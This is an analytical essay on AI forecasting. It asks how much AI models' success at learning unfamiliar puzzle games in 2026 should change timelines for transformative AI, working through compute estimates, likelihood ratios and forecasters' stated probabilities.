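### Why Cotra gave meta-learning less weight in 2022

By 2022 Cotra thought transformative AI depended less on fast learning than she had before. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, because AI would then speed up its own development and learn to do the rest.

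Programming is well suited to short horizons. Models have a huge amount of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program shows up in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. So models that learn slowly might transform AI research first, and models that learn as efficiently as people might come later. This was one of several reasons she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

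She had not concluded that meta-learning took little compute. She didn't count EfficientZero as evidence that it was unnecessary, because the agent spent its two hours learning things like which way the paddle moves, which a person would work out in 15 to 60 seconds. She still didn't count few-shot learning by language models either. She kept her estimate for the game learner, but it affected her timeline less.

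### How AdA compares

DeepMind's AdA, which learns new XLand games within minutes, is the closest to the model Cotra had in mind. It trained for five weeks on 64 chips. If each chip ran at its peak of roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second the whole time, training used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of her estimate.

But AdA is a smaller model and its games are much shorter, so a fair test of the formula has to use AdA's numbers. AdA has 353 million parameters, and a typical set of attempts at one game lasts perhaps 90 seconds. With these values, the formula gives a training requirement of 12 billion data points, or about 33,000 years of play. AdA had about 420 years, roughly 80 times less. For the formula to give that figure, AdA's effective horizon would have to be about one second.

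The one-second figure relies on a constant of 1,700 taken from other kinds of task, so it isn't a measurement. But it fits the idea that much of what a fast learner needs to learn gets feedback quickly. AdA's teacher and its selected games also made its training more efficient. The formula therefore probably overstates the compute needed to meta-learn short games. AdA provides no evidence about games that take hours to learn.

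### How the 2026 models compare

The systems that eventually matched people on unfamiliar puzzle games were general language models, and their training compute looks surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this includes RL and that many of the models used considerably less.

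| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's game learner | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Her formula |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.5–2 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Anthropic |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |

Anthropic's statement allows for exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. The table also omits GPT-6 Astra, the first model to match people on ARC-AGI-3.

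Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported training cost is also about the same as that of Cotra's game learner at the corrected price. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who says he heard from Anthropic that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

### Does the match count?

Training compute is of very little use for estimating the date, mainly because models had enough of it by Cotra's estimate long before they had the ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was already in Cotra's range. Yet in March 2026 frontier models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% that July, and the commenter guesses that both Opus models may have used under 10²⁶ FLOP. Something other than the amount of compute must explain most of that jump.

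The estimate also assumed the algorithms of 2020, and an operation achieves more with those of 2026. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two and a half years. OpenAI had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. At those rates, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would achieve as much as 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 2020, which is about 20 to 100 times Cotra's figure, so the two no longer match.

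They also match for the wrong reasons, because real models are far larger than Cotra assumed and have far shorter horizons, and these two differences largely cancel out. Her figure of 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a frontier model implies about 200 billion parameters in use at a time, nearly 70 times as many as her game learner has. By her formula, training a model that size with an hour-long horizon would take about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Real models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP because most of their training has a much shorter horizon. For the formula to match that, the effective horizon would have to be at most eight seconds.

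A match within a factor of ten wouldn't have been very impressive anyway. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises tenfold in about 17 months, so anything the largest models first achieved between late 2021 and mid-2024 would have matched. Companies have since stopped following that trend so closely, which makes a match even easier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training if OpenAI had kept scaling up as before, which it didn't.

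How the models learned is more informative than their total training compute. In 2020, Cotra described one view in which models gain most of their ability from predicting text and another in which long-horizon meta-learning accounts for most of the training compute. The 2026 results fit the first view much better. The best models improved nearly as much as people over 20 to 40 hours of Epoch AI's board game. If that ability had required a 30-hour horizon throughout training, a model of frontier size would have needed about 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 2,000 times what Grok 4 used.

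RL on long tasks may still have been essential, even if it used a small share of the training compute. AI companies don't publish how much compute they use for it, or how much of that goes to games. Without those figures, nobody can work out how much compute the ability to learn new games required, separately from the models' other abilities.

One could test Cotra's estimate directly by training a model of about 3 billion parameters only on a huge variety of games and then giving it an hour to learn a new one. By her formula, the training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which several companies could now easily afford. They have little reason to do it, since general models already learn some games quickly and can also write code.

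## Deciding how far the result should move a timeline

Training compute is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasters have to work from the result. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar puzzle games should move a forecast only if that success was more likely in a world where transformative AI is close than in one where it is decades away. If AI was going to learn such games quickly by 2026 in both kinds of world, the result doesn't help tell them apart, however impressive it is.

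### Bayes' rule for a milestone

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the news if timelines are short ÷ chance of the news if they are long

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, or odds of 0.25. The forecaster thinks AI had a 90% chance of reaching the milestone by late 2026 if transformative AI will arrive before 2030, and a 45% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so reaching the milestone raises the odds to 0.5 and the probability to 33%. If AI had missed the milestone, the ratio would have been 10 ÷ 55, or 0.18, and the probability would have dropped to about 4%. A forecaster who expected AI to reach the milestone if timelines are short should therefore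 update more if AI misses it than if AI reaches it.

The same method works on a whole timeline. Here is another forecaster's:

| Transformative AI arrives | Probability before | Chance of the milestone by late 2026 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 90% | 43% |
| In the 2030s | 25% | 60% | 24% |
| Later or never | 45% | 45% | 33% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products across all three rows. If the probability for the 2030s is spread evenly over the decade, this forecaster's median moves from 2038 to late 2032. That is a big change for fairly modest evidence, because the median of a flat distribution moves easily. Probabilities for a fixed date are a steadier measure of how much someone has changed their mind.

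### The 2023 probabilities

Forecasters rarely write down in advance how much a milestone would change their timelines. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil did so in the dialogue that Habryka recorded. For each stage of Kokotajlo's scenario, they gave their probability of AGI by 2027 if events had matched the scenario up to that point.

| Stage, and its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
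| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can use a mouse and keyboard (Q1 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent (Q3 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A model that plays board games and some video games decently on the first try (Q1 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Agents that millions treat as co-workers and that roughly double researchers' productivity at AI companies (Q3 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
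| 5. AI that does basically all of its company's AI research (Q1 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's likelihood ratio for the games stage is her odds after it divided by her odds before it:

(0.50 ÷ 0.50) ÷ (0.37 ÷ 0.63) = 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.3 for both Kokotajlo and Erdil. They started from very different probabilities, but the news would have had nearly the same effect on each.

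These ratios are small mainly because the scenario didn't specify how different the games were from what the model was trained on. One participant asked where the games would fall on a scale where 100 is "savannah to boardroom", Cotra's phrase for how brains that evolved to hunt antelope can also run companies.

A made-up example shows how this ambiguity shrinks the ratio. Suppose that in short-timeline worlds, AI has a 60% chance of reaching the games stage on games similar to its training games and a 20% chance of reaching it on very different ones. In long-timeline worlds, the chances are 50% and 5%. If we know only that AI has reached the stage, the ratio is 80 ÷ 55, or about 1.5. If we also know that the games were very different, the ratio is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. If they were similar, it is only 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.

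The ratios also cover more than games, because the same stage included a bigger model and a better harness.

Forecasters also can't simply apply them to September's result, because the scenario had a model playing games in early 2025 and Astra's result came about 18 months later. That delay is also evidence. Suppose the chance of reaching the stage on time was 70% in short-timeline worlds and 40% in long ones. Missing it gives a ratio of 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. If the chance of then reaching it by September 2026 was 80% in short-timeline worlds and 50% in long ones, success gives a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.8. With these numbers, someone who last updated in 2023 should be slightly less confident in short timelines, while someone who had already allowed for the delay should be more confident.

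### What far transfer would have meant to each of them

Erdil had the most to learn from a clear demonstration, because he thought weak transfer was one of the main reasons AI wouldn't speed up the economy very much. In his median scenario, AI systems in 2033 would be valuable but have bizarre gaps, and he pointed to reports that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe. When Cotra asked about an AI that learns its first shooter game in an hour, he said he would "probably update substantially" towards her view. If he had moved all the way from his 6% to her 20%, his likelihood ratio would have been 3.9.

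Cotra expected AI to transform research without this ability. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. Training would give the AI similar instincts for coding, and it could excel at AI research but be slow to learn anything very different. She thought this would leave awkward gaps that developers would have to fill with larger models or a lot of extra engineering. If she saw far transfer, she would expect everything to be faster and easier, and her timeline would look like Kokotajlo's. Moving from 20% to his 50% implies a ratio of 4.

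Kokotajlo's position is less clear. According to Habryka's opening summary, better transfer would have moved all three substantially. According to the closing summary, which all three approved, Kokotajlo didn't consider transfer a crux, and this fits his arguments better. He thought GPT-4 was already good enough at coding that a system able to do a remote engineer's job at OpenAI couldn't be very far away. Such a system would speed up AI research even if it learned new things slowly.

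The two people who cared most about far transfer gave it a ratio of about 4. Astra's result probably deserves a lower ratio, because the model may have trained on similar puzzles and nobody has shown it learning a shooter game in an hour.

### What they have said since September

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

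Erdil's main reason used to be weak transfer. Now it is his doubt that AI can keep making its own research much more efficient with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real data. Learning a puzzle game in few actions has little to do with that. He also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year, but his median date for full automation is 13 years later, in 2040, so he can't see success at games as a very strong sign that full automation is close. An AI could also beat a game without learning it quickly.

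His timeline has shortened a lot since 2023, but mostly before Astra. In the dialogue, his median for automating remote jobs was around 2065. In April 2025 he told Patel that an AI able to do everything a remote worker can would arrive around 2045. The two questions aren't identical, but his answers suggest that his timeline shortened by about 20 years before the September result and by about five years since. In 2025 he called AI companies' revenue a particularly important surprise, and said on Epoch AI's podcast that he had been too pessimistic about progress in maths.

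Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. In the November episode, he still listed inefficient use of data as a weakness of current systems, but he expected it to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI was doing the research. Since he expects fast learning to result from automated research, he has no reason to wait for it before predicting an intelligence explosion.

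Cotra doesn't seem to have published a revised forecast since September. In August, Planned Obsolescence reported that AI was reaching her 2026 milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, but she didn't think this should mechanically raise her probability of more extreme events. Some people she respects had already told her that her January predictions were too bullish.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer than they used to be. In 2023 Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 were 16 times Erdil's, while his odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 are now at least four times Erdil's. The forecasts seem to have converged because of broad progress in AI, and there is no sign that progress on games contributed much.

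### Games have clear goals

Cotra had another reason for caution in August. She had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and AI is disproportionately good at easily specified tasks.

Her results fit this explanation. AI was well ahead of her predictions in maths and a bit ahead in playing and designing games, but only roughly on track in video and logistics. She couldn't tell whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake. Organising a wedding for 100 was clearly still far off. She thought unreliability and poor judgement would be serious problems in a real project of that size.

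ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection, since players have to work out the goal themselves. But they still find out immediately when they finish a level, and the rules stay the same while they play. A couple planning a wedding, by contrast, may change their minds about what they want, and may not find out that the caterer was a bad choice until the day itself.

The objection matters less for AI research, where experiments often produce a number that researchers are trying to raise or lower. A forecaster should therefore give the result less weight when predicting the automation of all remote work than when predicting faster progress in AI.

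### Learning for an hour and learning for months

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI's biggest weakness is continual learning, the ability to keep improving over months of work. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast. They could become useful within a session after a few corrections, but they lost that understanding when it ended. A human editor got better by noticing small things about what Patel and the audience liked.

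Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each gets one attempt, and after the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next student. Nobody will learn to play from reading the notes, however good they become. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

A standard puzzle game is a very short test of this. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, roughly 7,700 times the median of 8.1 minutes taken by people who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game. The Earthborne Rangers experiment is better evidence, but its 20 to 40 hours of play are still only about a week's work.

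Patel also doubted that written summaries of what a model had learned would be enough. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Astra did very well with a harness that summarised long sessions, so this problem doesn't prevent strong results in puzzle games. But an editor's sense of timing is much harder to put into words than the rules of a grid puzzle, which a player can write down exactly.

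In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on how AI companies spend money. They pay for training environments that teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets, and most of this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. Companies could reply that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but thinks that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist, for example, may have to learn what a certain kind of immune cell looks like on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. Building a training program for every such task would cost more than it was worth.

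This example shows why the milestone matters. Recognising cells on one laboratory's slides is a small, unfamiliar task that a worker has to learn from a little experience, much like a new game. If Astra's ability carries over to such tasks, AI would be far more useful at work, even without months of continual learning.

Patel's critics gave several other replies:

- Notes may be enough. A commenter on the December post suggested that training in enough varied environments could produce agents that figure out a new situation as they go and store what they learn in files. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided some support for this.
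- Many copies can share what they learn. The same commenter imagined AI needing 1,000 times as much experience as a person but collecting it with tens of thousands of copies. With 10,000 copies, it would learn a job ten times faster than a person in calendar time. This wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise 1,000 times.
- Fast learning may come after automated research. An unsigned reply to the June post, almost certainly Kokotajlo's, gave a 50% chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028. Once AI could do the coding, an advance that would otherwise have come in 2032 might come within months.
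- The gap may be one of degree. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that RL could do something similar. AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but it was improving at both.

Greenblatt also explained why human-level sample efficiency would be such a big change if it applied to all of training. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and AI companies would soon be using 10²⁷ for a training run. A model that learned as efficiently as a brain could fit over 3,000 lifetimes of learning into that run, and Greenblatt expected such a model to be vastly superhuman. Astra learned quickly only in context, and its weights came from ordinary training, so its result doesn't show that AI has reached this point.

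Greenblatt expected AI to automate its own research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. If he is right, the shortest route to transformative AI doesn't require fast learning, which is another reason not to use a large likelihood ratio.

By November 2026, Patel's timeline had shortened. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, two years before the date Patel gave in 2025 for human-like learning on the job.

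### Learning in real organisations

In the 2025 exchange in Asterisk, Narayanan objected that an agent for something like booking travel will often need to learn from its failures inside real organisations. This limits how fast AI can improve, because collecting the experience takes time and people may not want to be test subjects while the agent is still making mistakes.

He also said that "significant generalization from games to more open-ended tasks" would count against his view, as would simulations that were truly convincing substitutes for the real world.

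Astra's result shows that a model with broad training can learn games. Narayanan was asking about the reverse, whether training on games makes a model better at messier work, so the result is not yet that kind of evidence. A developer could test for that improvement by giving one of two otherwise identical models extra training on games, then comparing how well each handles real travel bookings.

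Mistakes also do less harm in a game. A wrong key press loses one action, but an agent that books the wrong flight may cost its user hundreds of dollars. Narayanan thought the cost of errors helped explain why AI tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop. He said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably do something like shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. In August, Cotra judged that AI was a long way from being able to plan a wedding.

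Cotra worried that progress might not show up in this kind of work until late. In the same exchange, she described how companies might build a flexible, fast learner almost entirely from simulations and internal use, so that the public would meet a very capable system without having seen weaker versions. If she is right, slow progress at booking flights isn't very strong evidence that AI lacks the underlying ability.

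Narayanan agreed that he would change his mind substantially if he could see inside AI companies and found them rapidly trusting AI with broad decisions, such as buying supplies and moving large sums of money.

### Evidence from AI research

The most important new evidence outside games in autumn 2026 came from inside an AI company, though it was about the speed of research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

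This had a much larger effect on Kokotajlo than games did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, his version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. He had also given a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change.

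The estimate is quite uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout that range, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and describe their attempt to explain the model's error as highly preliminary.

Still, the 2023 probabilities suggest that forecasters are right to care more about this report than about games. The report most resembles the fourth stage of Kokotajlo's scenario, in which AI doubles researchers' productivity. The implied likelihood ratios for that stage were 3.9 for Kokotajlo, 3.0 for Cotra and 2.4 for Erdil, roughly two to three times their ratios for games.

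Erdil's ratio for the fifth stage was far higher, at about 44, because he took "basically all the work" to mean that AI was running the whole company. He thought that would almost require AGI already. If AI did only the research, he said, he might hardly change his forecast.

Forecasters shouldn't multiply the ratios for games and research as if the two were independent, because the same general improvement in models could have caused both the success at games and the faster research. Someone who has already concluded from the faster research that current models are very capable learns less from their success at games.

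### Choosing a likelihood ratio

A ratio of about 1.7 for the September result seems reasonable in a forecast of when AI will be able to do nearly any remote job. Cotra implied that ratio for a model that could play some games decently on the first try. Astra's result is stronger in that ARC Prize compared the model with people on games it had not seen, but weaker in that the games were all short puzzles in the same format.

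For a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, 1.2 seems closer. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt all expected such automation to be possible without human-like learning, and METR's report is more direct evidence.

The table applies these ratios, and the ratio of 4 for far transfer, to the three probabilities from 2023.

| Probability before | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 1.7 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
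| 6% | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 63% | 80% |

These ratios apply to someone who made their last forecast just before September and hadn't assumed a result like Astra's was coming. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had already risen sharply in July, so anyone who revised their timeline then should make a smaller change now.
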